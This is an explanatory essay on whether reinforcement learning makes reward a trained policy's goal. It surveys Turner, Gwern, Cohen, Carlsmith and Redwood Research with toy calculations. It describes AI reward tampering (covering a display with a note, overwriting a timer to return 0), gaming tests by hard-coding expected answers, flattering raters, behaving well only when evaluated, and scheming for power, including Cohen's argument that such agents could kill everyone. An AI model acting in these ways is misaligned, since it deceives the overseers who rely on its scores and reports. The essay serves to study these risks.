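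Low loss alone isn't enough for training to arrive at a policy. Gradient descent moves by small local improvements, so Hubinger and colleagues say a policy must also be reachable by a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. An elaborate mechanism that helps only when most of its parts are in place may never develop. They suggest that a local process would tend to build mechanisms for pursuing a proxy first, because a policy that pursues the base objective itself would need those mechanisms and also a model of how the proxy relates to the base objective.

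The initial weights can affect the trained policy even when training reaches zero loss. Suppose a network in the corridor receives two signals. The coin signal is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and the wall signal is always 1. The network multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results, and moves right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. During training the coin is always on the right and the target total is 1, so the loss is ½(1 − w_coin − w_wall)². The gradient is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount and any initial difference between them remains.

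| Starting weights (coin, wall) | Final weights | Training loss | Total when the coin is on the left | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | Left, to the coin |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | +0.8 | Right, away from the coin |

Both networks have the lowest possible training loss, so selection for low loss can't explain why they behave differently when the coin moves. The difference comes from their initial weights. In a large network the initial weights are random and nobody knows in advance which differences will persist, but the example shows that selection for low loss can fully explain a policy's score without fully explaining the policy.

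### The loss that gradient descent approximately follows

The size of the steps also influences where training ends up. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compared gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path that the parameters would follow if the steps were infinitely small. They found that gradient descent with step size h stays closer to the flow for a modified loss:

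L(θ) + (h/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The added term is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so it penalises steep regions. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −h∇L. Over the same time h, gradient flow moves them by −h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The extra term appears because the slope changes along the way. Gradient descent therefore differs from the flow by about −(h²/2)H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so adding (h/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss that the flow follows produces this difference over time h.

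With L = θ²/2, a starting value of 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves θ to 0.9. Gradient flow would take it to about 0.9048 on L and about 0.9003 on the modified loss. The program still computes the gradient of L. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes clear that the actual step equals −h∇L. The extra term in the modified loss appears only when the step is compared with the continuous path.

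Barrett and Dherin also studied a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. When the correct output equals the input, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − h²(1 − ab)², where h is the step size. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, gradient flow ends with a² + b² at about 4.47, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.3 ends at about 4.14. Gradient descent reaches smaller parameters, in a flatter part of the loss surface. Both endpoints compute the same function, so the policy is unaffected. In larger networks, parameters with equal training loss can give different answers on new inputs. Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates were associated with flatter solutions and better test accuracy in image classifiers. Adding the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly also improved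 accuracy, which supports their explanation.

Their theorem covers sufficiently smooth losses, moderate step sizes and training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The modified loss has the same global minima as the original, and the extra term does not help gradient descent escape local ones. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a similar penalty for training on small batches, using each batch's gradient. The result is different for Adam, an adaptive method commonly used to train language models. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that the corresponding term involves a different measure of gradient size and typically works against reducing it. Training therefore does not always favour flat regions.

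### What selection still predicts

Christiano's claim that training corrects high-loss behaviour requires that the behaviour occur in training and that a nearby change in the parameters lower the loss. It doesn't require a population of networks. His claim about new environments is weaker. The network that relied on the wall had a perfect record in an environment where the two signals always matched. A wider range of environments would have exposed its reliance on the wall, which is why Christiano made breadth a condition.

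Selection can also disfavour some internal causes of behaviour. *The behavioral selection model* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to rate outputs. An agent that cares only about passing correct tests will get less reward than one that also passes erroneous tests and produces outputs the reward model rates highly. If the developers intended the first motivation, their own reward selects against it. But agents with very different motivations would get the maximum reward. An agent might pursue reward itself, pursue a long-term goal that requires being deployed, or follow a collection of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour.

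To choose between them, the essay compares selection to evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which has to be combined with a prior. Simple motivations may have an advantage because they need fewer parameters, and fast ones because they need less computation. Imitating human text before reinforcement learning provides another prior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting flaws in the reward because they never tried to, even though doing so would have raised their scores.

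If the order of events matters enough, even this approach stops being useful. The essay describes an AI that training penalises a few times, early on, for cheating crudely. The AI may then never try a subtler version that would have earned more. *Physics of RL: Toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward-seeking* (2026) adds that training may favour a motivation because its results improve quickly, even if the motivation is ineffective at first. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that an AI's own reflection, which the model omits, might be the main influence on its motivations.

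### Selection by researchers

Researchers, unlike gradient descent, compare many trained networks. They try different algorithms, architectures and settings, and keep the ones whose policies achieve high reward. They also consider how much computing and data a method needs and whether it works on many tasks. They tend to drop algorithms that often get stuck with a poor policy in favour of ones that don't. This selection makes high reward on familiar tasks more likely than the mathematics of any single algorithm would suggest. Researchers are optimisers in a straightforward sense, because they search for methods that raise the score, but this is no evidence that the resulting network has the same goal.

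Before releasing a model, developers also test it on things the training loss didn't measure, and may retrain or reject it. *The behavioral selection model* argues that this can reverse the ranking produced by reward. A policy that takes any reward on offer, even for harmful behaviour, could do best in training and then fail an honest test. But repeated testing also creates selection pressure. If developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes, they may produce a model that behaves well only in evaluations, or one that is better at recognising them. The essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

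## The view that loss and reward shape a policy without becoming its goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward changes a network's parameters, and that this alone is no reason to expect the resulting policy to pursue reward. He predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above other things. He also argues that reward is a different kind of thing from a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are.

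### What counts as a reward optimiser

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, reliably chooses the reward. Under this definition, the agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. Ordinary training rarely offers this choice, because completing the task and getting reward usually go together.

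Suppose an engineer places a coin that no longer earns reward at one end of the corridor, and a switch that sets the reward variable to 1 at the other. A reward optimiser goes to the switch whichever end it is at, and an agent that cares about coins goes to the coin. The agent that always moves right reaches whichever is on the right, so it is neither optimising reward nor seeking coins.

### Pizza, trash and blue walls

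Turner's main illustration is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which triggers credit assignment, a process that reinforces the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward, making them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, and that a hungry person with a slice in front of them should take a bite. None of them is about reward. If the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and the diner would have moved a little towards caring about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen, but regards it as only one way an agent's values could develop.

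Turner suspects that the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Suppose a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and the robot later works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why the robot would want that, when its training has only strengthened computations about trash. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might still take control of the button to prevent people from changing its values. Pope classed this as seeking power rather than reward.

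Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that produced it. He withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. To see the difference, suppose a robot's logit for grabbing is a weighted sum of three signals, each on (1) or off (0), and its logit for doing nothing is fixed at 0. The robot grabs the trash and gets a reward of 1, and REINFORCE updates the weights with a step size of 1.

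| Signal | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash in view | 1 | 1 | 1.269 |
| Wall is blue | 1 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Grabbing will earn reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of grabbing was 0.731, so the weight of every signal that was on increases by 0.269. The wall's colour did not influence the decision, since its weight was 0, but the update strengthens it as much as it does the signal that influenced the decision. The weight of the signal for expected reward does not change because that signal was off.

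Some readers ask why a young agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner replies that one could equally ask why it wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". The comparison works if nothing in the network tracks expected reward. If something does, and it is active when the agent acts, the update strengthens it too.

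Reward also differs from wall colour in that it accompanies every task, as Turner acknowledges. If a robot learns ten tasks, a signal for expected reward could be on in all ten, while a signal for "trash in view" is on in only one and gets a tenth as many updates. Turner replies that broad training favours agents that value the rewarded activities just as strongly, and that a desire for reward is only one of the values that would produce the same decisions.

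### Why high reward in training does not settle the matter

Turner argues that training can select for policies that get high reward without producing policies that optimise reward, contrary to what some people infer. His example is evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at spreading one's genes, including through relatives) without producing people who pursue it. He adds that, as with the button and the lamp, agents pursuing something that always accompanies reward do just as well as agents pursuing reward itself.

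They tie only while the two coincide perfectly, and a faulty grader breaks the tie in favour of the policy that tracks the grader.

Another reason for expecting reward optimisers comes from convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm arrives at the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with the estimated value of every state and repeatedly updates it:

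V(s) ← max_a [r(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is the discount factor. Turner's example of a distant temptation is cocaine on the other side of the world. In the corridor, suppose the coin in cell 9 is worth 1, a drug in cell 1 is worth 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent is in cell 5. The first sweep through the table gives cell 2 a value of 10 and cell 8 a value of 1. Each later sweep spreads the values one cell further. After four sweeps, going left from cell 5 is worth 7.29 and going right is worth 0.729, so the agent walks to the drug, although it has never been there.

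A REINFORCE agent can find the drug only by chance. If it moves right with probability 0.881, as the corridor agent did after its first success, it makes four left moves in a row about once in 5,000 episodes, and each further success with the coin makes that sequence rarer. The theorems assume that the algorithm covers every state and action. Turner points out that a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't show that a real agent will find its reward button and learn to press it.

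An agent might also avoid the button deliberately. Turner expects a capable agent that cares about trash to foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that it would then put away less trash. A comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner agreed was plausible, applies this to an agent trained on human approval. In this scenario, the agent first becomes honest because honesty earns approval early on. It later realises that tricking people would also earn approval, and it avoids tricking them so that training won't reinforce it.

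Daniel Filan doubted this story because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which would lead the agent towards manipulation. Turner replied that the agent would refine the habit to exclude experiments likely to corrupt its values, as a curious person may explore mathematics without exploring crime. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how updates will change it can also predict the reward, and will pursue it. His conclusion follows only if the agent rates futures by predicted reward, unlike the cleaning robot, which rates its plans by how much trash they would leave. The dispute is about which kind of agent training produces.

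### Reward and utility

Turner's second claim is that a reward function supplies a reinforcement schedule, a plan for which behaviour to strengthen and when. He thinks most practitioners instead read it like a utility function, which measures how good an outcome is, as if a reward of 1 for clean floors meant that clean floors are worth 1. Turner's claim doesn't depend on what trained agents turn out to want.

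He cites reward shaping as the most prominent case of practitioners already treating reward this way. Engineers who shape a reward add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. In the corridor, the untrained agent reaches the coin in only one episode out of 16, so an engineer might also reward each step to the right. Half of the agent's first moves would then earn a reward. The engineer adds this reward for its effect on the parameters, not because anyone thinks it is good for the agent to be in cell 6.

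*Risks from Learned Optimization* already contained the point, according to two of its authors, Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk. Hubinger replied that the paper was explicit that nobody knows how to train an agent that optimises a specified reward function. Van Merwijk said that its account of deceptive alignment makes sense only if the base optimiser merely reinforces computations in the model. He asked what would change if one called a reward function an objective while accepting that it affects behaviour only through reinforcement and doesn't encode the model's goal. Turner answered that this was like calling a blue cake red. Turner also reported that a senior researcher had made the mistake his essay warns against when asked what a particular training setup would produce. After rereading *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik's essay on "optimised" and "optimising", Turner concluded that some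 earlier writers had understood the issue better than he had thought.

Turner, Hubinger and van Merwijk therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether "base objective" is a harmless name for the training criterion. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested distinguishing the learning algorithm's optimisation target from the policy's. He disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one target.

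The wording matters more when it affects what researchers do. Turner advises them to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and to study how to grow good cognition inside the agent. He doubts that anyone knows which reward schedules would do this. Ngo replied that researchers can do useful work on reward functions without fully understanding their effects. An agent that earns reward for lying will probably become less honest, so catching more of its lies is an improvement even if nobody knows exactly how this changes the network.

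### Gwern's objection

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its later relative PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Model-free methods adjust an agent's behaviour without building a model that predicts the consequences of its actions, whereas model-based methods use such a model to compare possible actions. In the original essay, Turner had written that he started with model-free methods but thought the main lessons applied more widely.

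The writer Gwern considers the essay harmful. He argues that its claim applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which includes neither humans nor language models, and that readers come away believing something much broader. He also argues that the claim fails within its stated scope, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does model-based reinforcement learning internally.

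His example is a choice between two levers, of which the left gives more reward. REINFORCE trains a simple network that takes no input, and the network learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left one unless it is trained further. Gwern agrees that reward is not this network's optimisation target. He then replaces it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and gives it its past rewards as input. If the levers often swap during training, REINFORCE can produce a network that changes levers after a run of failures while its weights stay fixed.

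Gwern describes such a network as equivalent to one that does Bayesian inference about whether a swap has happened. Suppose the good lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent. A failure is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the chance of a swap was 1 in 1,000 before the failures, the odds start at 1 to 999. Four failures in a row bring them to 256 to 999, and a fifth brings them to 1,024 to 999, so the network should now change levers.

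This network can also meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser if the task is to earn payouts and the reward is the numbers fed to the network. If an engineer feeds it high numbers whenever it pulls a lever that pays nothing, it will keep pulling that lever. Restricting the claim to policy-gradient training therefore doesn't rule out reward optimisers, because the restriction applies to the training algorithm and Gwern's argument is about the resulting policy. But the example doesn't show that reward optimisers are typical. The network receives the reward as an input and has to track it to do well, whereas a language model that is scored once, after finishing its answer, may never receive the score as an input.

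Gwern goes further and says that reward is the optimisation target of humans and language models, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude models exploit flawed tests. That conclusion needs more support, because a model could exploit flawed tests out of a habit that training strengthened, without pursuing a score. Many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences in place of their real lives, which suggests that they care about other things. But Turner concedes in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

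### AlphaZero

Gwern's other main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It contains an explicit search, written by its programmers, and a neural network that guides the search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During training, the program plays against itself and updates the network to bring these estimates closer to the actual results.

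To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. At each position s in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

Q is the average of the values found so far after that move. The bonus u is larger for moves the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. If the game has ended there, the search uses the actual result instead.

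Suppose AlphaZero can capture a knight or make a quiet move. The network rates the position after the capture at 0.4 and the position after the quiet move at 0.1. A second simulation of the capture ends with AlphaZero checkmated, which scores −1, so the capture's average falls to −0.3 and the search now favours the quiet move. Gwern sees the network as a cache that saves the search from recomputing everything. With enough search, he argues, actual results replace all the estimates, so the system as a whole optimises the reward. He notes that programs of this type readily give up pieces or territory to make a narrow victory safer, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

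Turner replies that searching with a learned estimate of reward differs from searching on reward itself. The estimate may track something that only correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. If most of the optimisation came from searching directly on the reward signal, he would agree that reward was the system's main target.

An engineer could separate these contributions by reversing the sign of the final result in the search code without changing the network. In an endgame, where many simulations reach the end of the game, the program would steer towards being checkmated. In the opening, where nearly all the values come from the network, it would still play to win. So the reward function directly determines some of AlphaZero's choices, and a learned estimate of the reward determines the others.

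It is reasonable to say that AlphaZero pursues the outcome its reward function scores. It sacrifices pieces, which is good evidence that it is not simply collecting them. But the sacrifices can't show that it prefers reward to winning, because the two are the same in the games it plays. No chess move overwrites the number that records the result, and AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves. AlphaZero therefore never faces the choice between task and reward that Turner's test for a reward optimiser requires.

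### Target states and success metrics

One of Turner's critics accepts that agents typically don't pursue reward as such but denies that reward only shapes their dispositions. The critic distinguishes two things people call goals. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is, such as the value the brain's reward signal conveys when a person eats the ice cream. On this view, reward is a success metric but not a target state, and agents acquire their target states by optimising it.

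The argument relies on continual learners, which pursue their current targets while still finding out which targets are worth pursuing. Suppose someone can buy ice cream from a familiar stall, where it is worth 0.6 to them, or from a new one, where it is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and one visit is enough to find out which. For a single purchase, the familiar stall is better on average, by 0.6 to 0.5. Over ten purchases, the familiar stall gives a total of 6, while trying the new stall once and then going to whichever is better gives an average total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25. To see that trying the new stall is worthwhile, the person has to compare the immediate loss and the value of the information on the same scale. The critic also cites a dominant view in neuroscience that animals compare options in a "common currency" of value.

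This is a good reason to think that an agent that explores deliberately needs some measure of expected value. It is a weaker reason to think that every learner needs one, because the corridor agent explores by choosing its moves at random. The person in the example may also want good ice cream and use the measure to compare stalls, without wanting the measure itself to be high. The critic allows for this by treating reward signals as evidence of value rather than as value itself.

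The distinction also complicates Turner's comparison with evolution. Natural selection produced brains with their own reward signals, and people acquire most of their particular aims during their lifetimes by learning from those signals. People don't pursue genetic fitness, which shows that they didn't inherit evolution's success metric. This is weaker evidence about how closely an agent's aims will follow the reward it learns from directly, which is the relation that matters for a trained policy.

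### Turner's 2025 revision

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his 2022 essay. He replied on 19 December 2025 with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, arguing that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to increase the numerical reward for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible integer, or by searching for the exact input that a reward model scores highest. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce outputs that earn more reward, such as writing a test's expected answers into its program. He considers nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

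Turner now separates three claims. The first is that the definition of reward does not make it an agent's optimisation target, although some prominent researchers have assumed it does. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He stands by both, and training a reward optimiser would not refute either. The third is an empirical prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise their reward signal. He thinks the evidence so far supports this prediction, and he has published conditions under which he would consider it wrong.

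However, he has given up one of his arguments for the third claim. He reasoned that a desire for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning. A new network has no concept of reward at that stage, so other values would form first, as people come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning starts. In the example of the trash-collecting robot, the signal for expected reward could then be active from the first step, and its weight would grow along with the others. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining. He says he was then thinking mainly of robots that learn from scratch.

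This is one of three reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that models learn from their training text that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act accordingly when they classify themselves as clever AIs. The third is that setting a language model's priorities seems easier than he expected, so a developer could probably instruct or train one to prioritise reward. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

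Some cases are hard to place on either side of his division. One reader recalled a model that had to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned 0, which looks like reward tampering. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming, but accepted that there are probably borderline cases. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, where training reinforces undesired behaviour that scores well, from task gaming, where a model cheats on a task given to it in context. A chatbot that learns to flatter its raters is exploiting a misspecified reward without cheating on any stated task. Task gaming can occur even if no program is computing a reward, as when a deployed model fakes a user's test results.

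Turner's division affects which precautions come first. Other readers questioned whether it matters in practice, since the two kinds of AI would behave alike unless one had a chance to overwrite the stored score. If a model pursues the reward signal, developers mainly need to secure the grader and the stored score against it. If it has learned to satisfy tests by any available means, even a perfectly secure score won't help, and developers need better tests and some idea of what the model will do on tasks that nobody grades.

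## The view that a capable policy can come to pursue reward itself

An agent that maximises reward by definition will tamper with its reward whenever doing so would increase it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes such an agent and analyses its incentives, which include rewriting the program that computes its reward. This doesn't address Turner's doubt that training produces such an agent. Two other arguments assume less. One concerns an agent that doesn't yet know what its reward stands for, and the other training on many different tasks.

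### An agent that has to learn what its reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and it must work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because rewards are the agent's only evidence about what satisfies people.

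Suppose a robot cleans a room, and every evening a person scores the room's cleanliness from 0 to 1 and types the score into a display. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the robot as its reward. The robot considers two hypotheses, that its reward is the room's cleanliness and that it is whatever number the camera reads. While the person scores accurately, both hypotheses predict the same reward every evening, so the evidence never changes their relative probability.

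The robot could tell the two hypotheses apart by covering the display with a note that says "1" and leaving the room dirty. The room hypothesis predicts a reward of 0, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The camera reads 1, which rules out the room hypothesis. The camera hypothesis passes every test of this kind because the robot's rewards come from the camera.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose a day's cleaning earns 0.6, and the robot gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. Over 100 days, cleaning every day earns 60. If the robot tries the note on the first day and the room hypothesis is right, it loses one day's reward and ends with 59.4. If the camera hypothesis is right, it leaves the note up and ends with 100. The expected total is about 63.5, so the robot should try the note. The test is worthwhile only if the robot plans at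 least 14 days ahead. If it gave the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.001, it would have to plan about 1,500 days ahead.

Once the note has worked, the robot has a reason to stop people from taking it down. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind that plans over the long term would end up killing everyone. That conclusion depends on six assumptions, and a policy trained by gradient descent may violate any of them.

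| Assumption | When it may fail for a trained policy |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its rewards, at least as well as a person | The policy has habits that earned reward and no beliefs about where reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | The policy explores by chance, or its developers keep it close to imitating people |
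| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal | The policy knows only a simple world such as a chessboard, or its starting weights favour the task |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | The policy plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it | The developers seal off the policy and its human operator until the episode ends |
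| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | The policy isn't capable enough |

Of the assumptions, the first fits ordinary policy-gradient training least well. Cohen's agent treats rewards as data about its goal, but a policy trained with REINFORCE need never observe its rewards. A robot trained this way might stick a note on the display by accident and then do it more often, but it wouldn't do so to find out what its reward meant.

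The third assumption fails for a program like AlphaZero. Cohen grants that an agent that has seen only chess positions will probably favour "reward comes from winning" over a hypothesis about a memory cell in a computer, which takes much more to specify. But he expects the assumption to hold for agents that do economically useful work, because they have to model the real world and will often start from a pretrained model that already describes it. On the second assumption, he accepts that developers often keep policies close to human behaviour for unrelated reasons, but he expects this to become less useful once policies outperform people. Even in deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave only a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who ignored his argument would violate at least one assumption.

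### Must a versatile agent model its reward?

Cohen also argues for the first assumption without starting from an idealised agent. Suppose training repeatedly puts an agent into an unfamiliar video game and lets it play 50 times. To do well, the agent has to notice in the early rounds what earns reward and use this in the later ones. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. An agent that performs well in a wide enough range of environments must therefore be able to do it. Cohen expects an agent that has found this strategy effective in new games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

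The network in Gwern's objection to Turner, which learns to follow a swapping lever, is a small example of such an agent. The argument shows that some tasks require a policy to track reward within an episode. It gives less support to the claim that the policy will pursue the reward signal even when that conflicts with the task. A person playing an unfamiliar game also experiments to find out what scores points, but most players don't want points that come from editing the console's memory. A policy could likewise use the score as evidence of how to play well. Turner's test, which offers a choice between reward and the task, would show whether it pursues the score itself.

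Most people don't devote their lives to triggering their brains' reward signals. Cohen also argues that this is weak evidence about reinforcement learners, because people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't learn through reward. But a language model also acquires much of its character before reinforcement learning begins, by imitating human text. If drives from another source explain why people don't pursue reward at all costs, the same explanation could apply to a pretrained model.

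### Why training on many tasks might favour reward-seeking

Developers train a modern language model on many tasks with different graders. Aiming to pass unit tests helps the model score well on programming tasks but doesn't help it write a summary, whereas aiming to do what the grader rewards applies to both. Redwood Research suggests that this generality might favour reward-seeking, for the same reason that a signal active in all ten of a robot's tasks gets more updates than one active in a single task.

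Aims such as being helpful or honest also apply to most tasks, but a policy with these aims loses reward wherever the grader prefers something else. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) borrows an example in which someone asks an AI system whether it wants to help humans. A human rater will plausibly prefer a warm "yes" to a rambling answer about how poorly human words describe the system's decisions, even if the rambling answer is truer. A policy that aims at high ratings gives the warm answer, but so may a policy that has only learned that such answers do well.

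Carlsmith adds that developers can train away aims that are easy to separate from reward. If a model has learned to follow its curiosity, they can put it in situations where curiosity earns a low score, and training will weaken the habit. A policy that aims at reward still gets a high score in those situations. He therefore thinks it natural to give special weight to the hypothesis that training produces goals close to reward, but he insists that the structure of training doesn't settle whether it does.

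A collection of narrow aims, such as one for programming and another for summaries, can score as well as reward-seeking. Redwood Research calls this a kludge. Generality therefore gives reward-seeking no advantage in final score over a complete kludge, though it might make reward-seeking easier for training to find or simpler to represent. Other patterns are general too. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Following instructions also applies nearly everywhere, and developers can bring this motive closer to the maximum score by inoculation prompting. This means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable on the present task, so that the exploit counts as following instructions.

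### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

The toy model in *Physics of RL* concerns whether reward-seeking can spread before narrower skills make it unnecessary. It divides training episodes into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. In any one environment,

expected reward = p · s_R + (1 − p) · s_L

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking episode. The essay calls the average reward in such episodes the reward-seeking skill, s_R, and the average reward in the other episodes the local skill, s_L. All three change during training, and each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score.

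If p is the sigmoid of a logit z, meaning p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), following the gradient of expected reward changes z at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

Reward-seeking spreads while s_R is higher than s_L, but very slowly when p is small. Suppose the model thinks about reward in 1 per cent of episodes (p), scoring 0.8 when it does (s_R) and 0.4 when it doesn't (s_L), and both skills follow the gradient at the same learning rate. The local skill gets 99 per cent of the practice. By the time it has risen to 0.8, p has grown only to about 1.01 per cent, and the advantage of thinking about reward has almost disappeared. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts ahead and the local skill improves slowly, or if its own skill improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

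Suppose the model trains on many such environments at once, and that the habit of thinking about reward carries over fully between environments but the skills don't carry over at all. With N environments, z changes N times as fast, while each local skill improves no faster than before. With the same starting numbers, reward-seeking takes over at about 70 environments. If the model initially thinks about reward in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, it takes over at about 700.

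*Physics of RL* similarly finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training must be before it becomes dominant. The boundary between training that produces this outcome and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments that differed from one another gave similar results, provided that reward-seeking improved performance on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

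The model's result depends mostly on those two conditions, which are assumptions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the policy does think about reward, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. A programmer who wants to please an examiner still needs to know how to program. If practice at programming also raised s_R, reward-seeking would spread more easily. One reader objected that the model leaves out the resources needed to maintain skills. A single general skill could need fewer resources than thousands of local ones, which would favour reward-seeking even if it started out rare. But if reward-seeking merely relies on the local skills, it needs resources on top of theirs, so training would do little to favour it. The essay proposes testing the assumptions on small language models whose initial skills and habits researchers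 can measure or set.

The model also doesn't distinguish between different meanings of "reward". It counts an episode as reward-seeking whether the policy is thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or which number a memory cell holds. Gao pointed out that these are different facts about the world. A policy that always considers what the grader wants may never want to tamper with a memory cell.

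### Reward as an end and reward as a means

Carlsmith uses the term "training-gamer" for a policy that understands how training evaluates it and tries to do well according to some part of that process, such as the data from its sensors, the rating from a reward model or the update to its weights. He compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets.

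A terminal training-gamer, which Carlsmith also calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker, values doing well in the evaluation for its own sake, like an employee who loves getting good reviews. An instrumental training-gamer pursues reward as a way to get something else, like an employee who wants good reviews in order to get a raise. The further aim could be almost anything, such as raises for the people who designed the policy. If the policy wants reward as a means to gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems, Carlsmith calls it a schemer. This category includes the policies in most accounts of deceptive alignment.

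An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the period whose consequences training pressures the policy to care about. Training doesn't penalise a policy for ignoring what happens after the episode. Carlsmith's episode may differ from what engineers call an episode. If they score a model's report on its work separately from the work itself, the report is a separate episode even if both are in the same transcript. A terminal training-gamer wants only the reward that training pressures it to maximise. Carlsmith thinks people move too quickly from saying a model has this goal to saying it wants as much reward as possible for all time.

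Terminal and instrumental training-gamers choose the same actions, and so get the same scores, as long as a grader scores everything they do and a high score serves the instrumental kind's further aim. Redwood Research suggests that training might still favour the terminal kind. An instrumental training-gamer has to work out how reward serves its real aim and check whether it still does. If this reasoning never changes the policy's actions during training, it may disappear, leaving a policy that just pursues reward.

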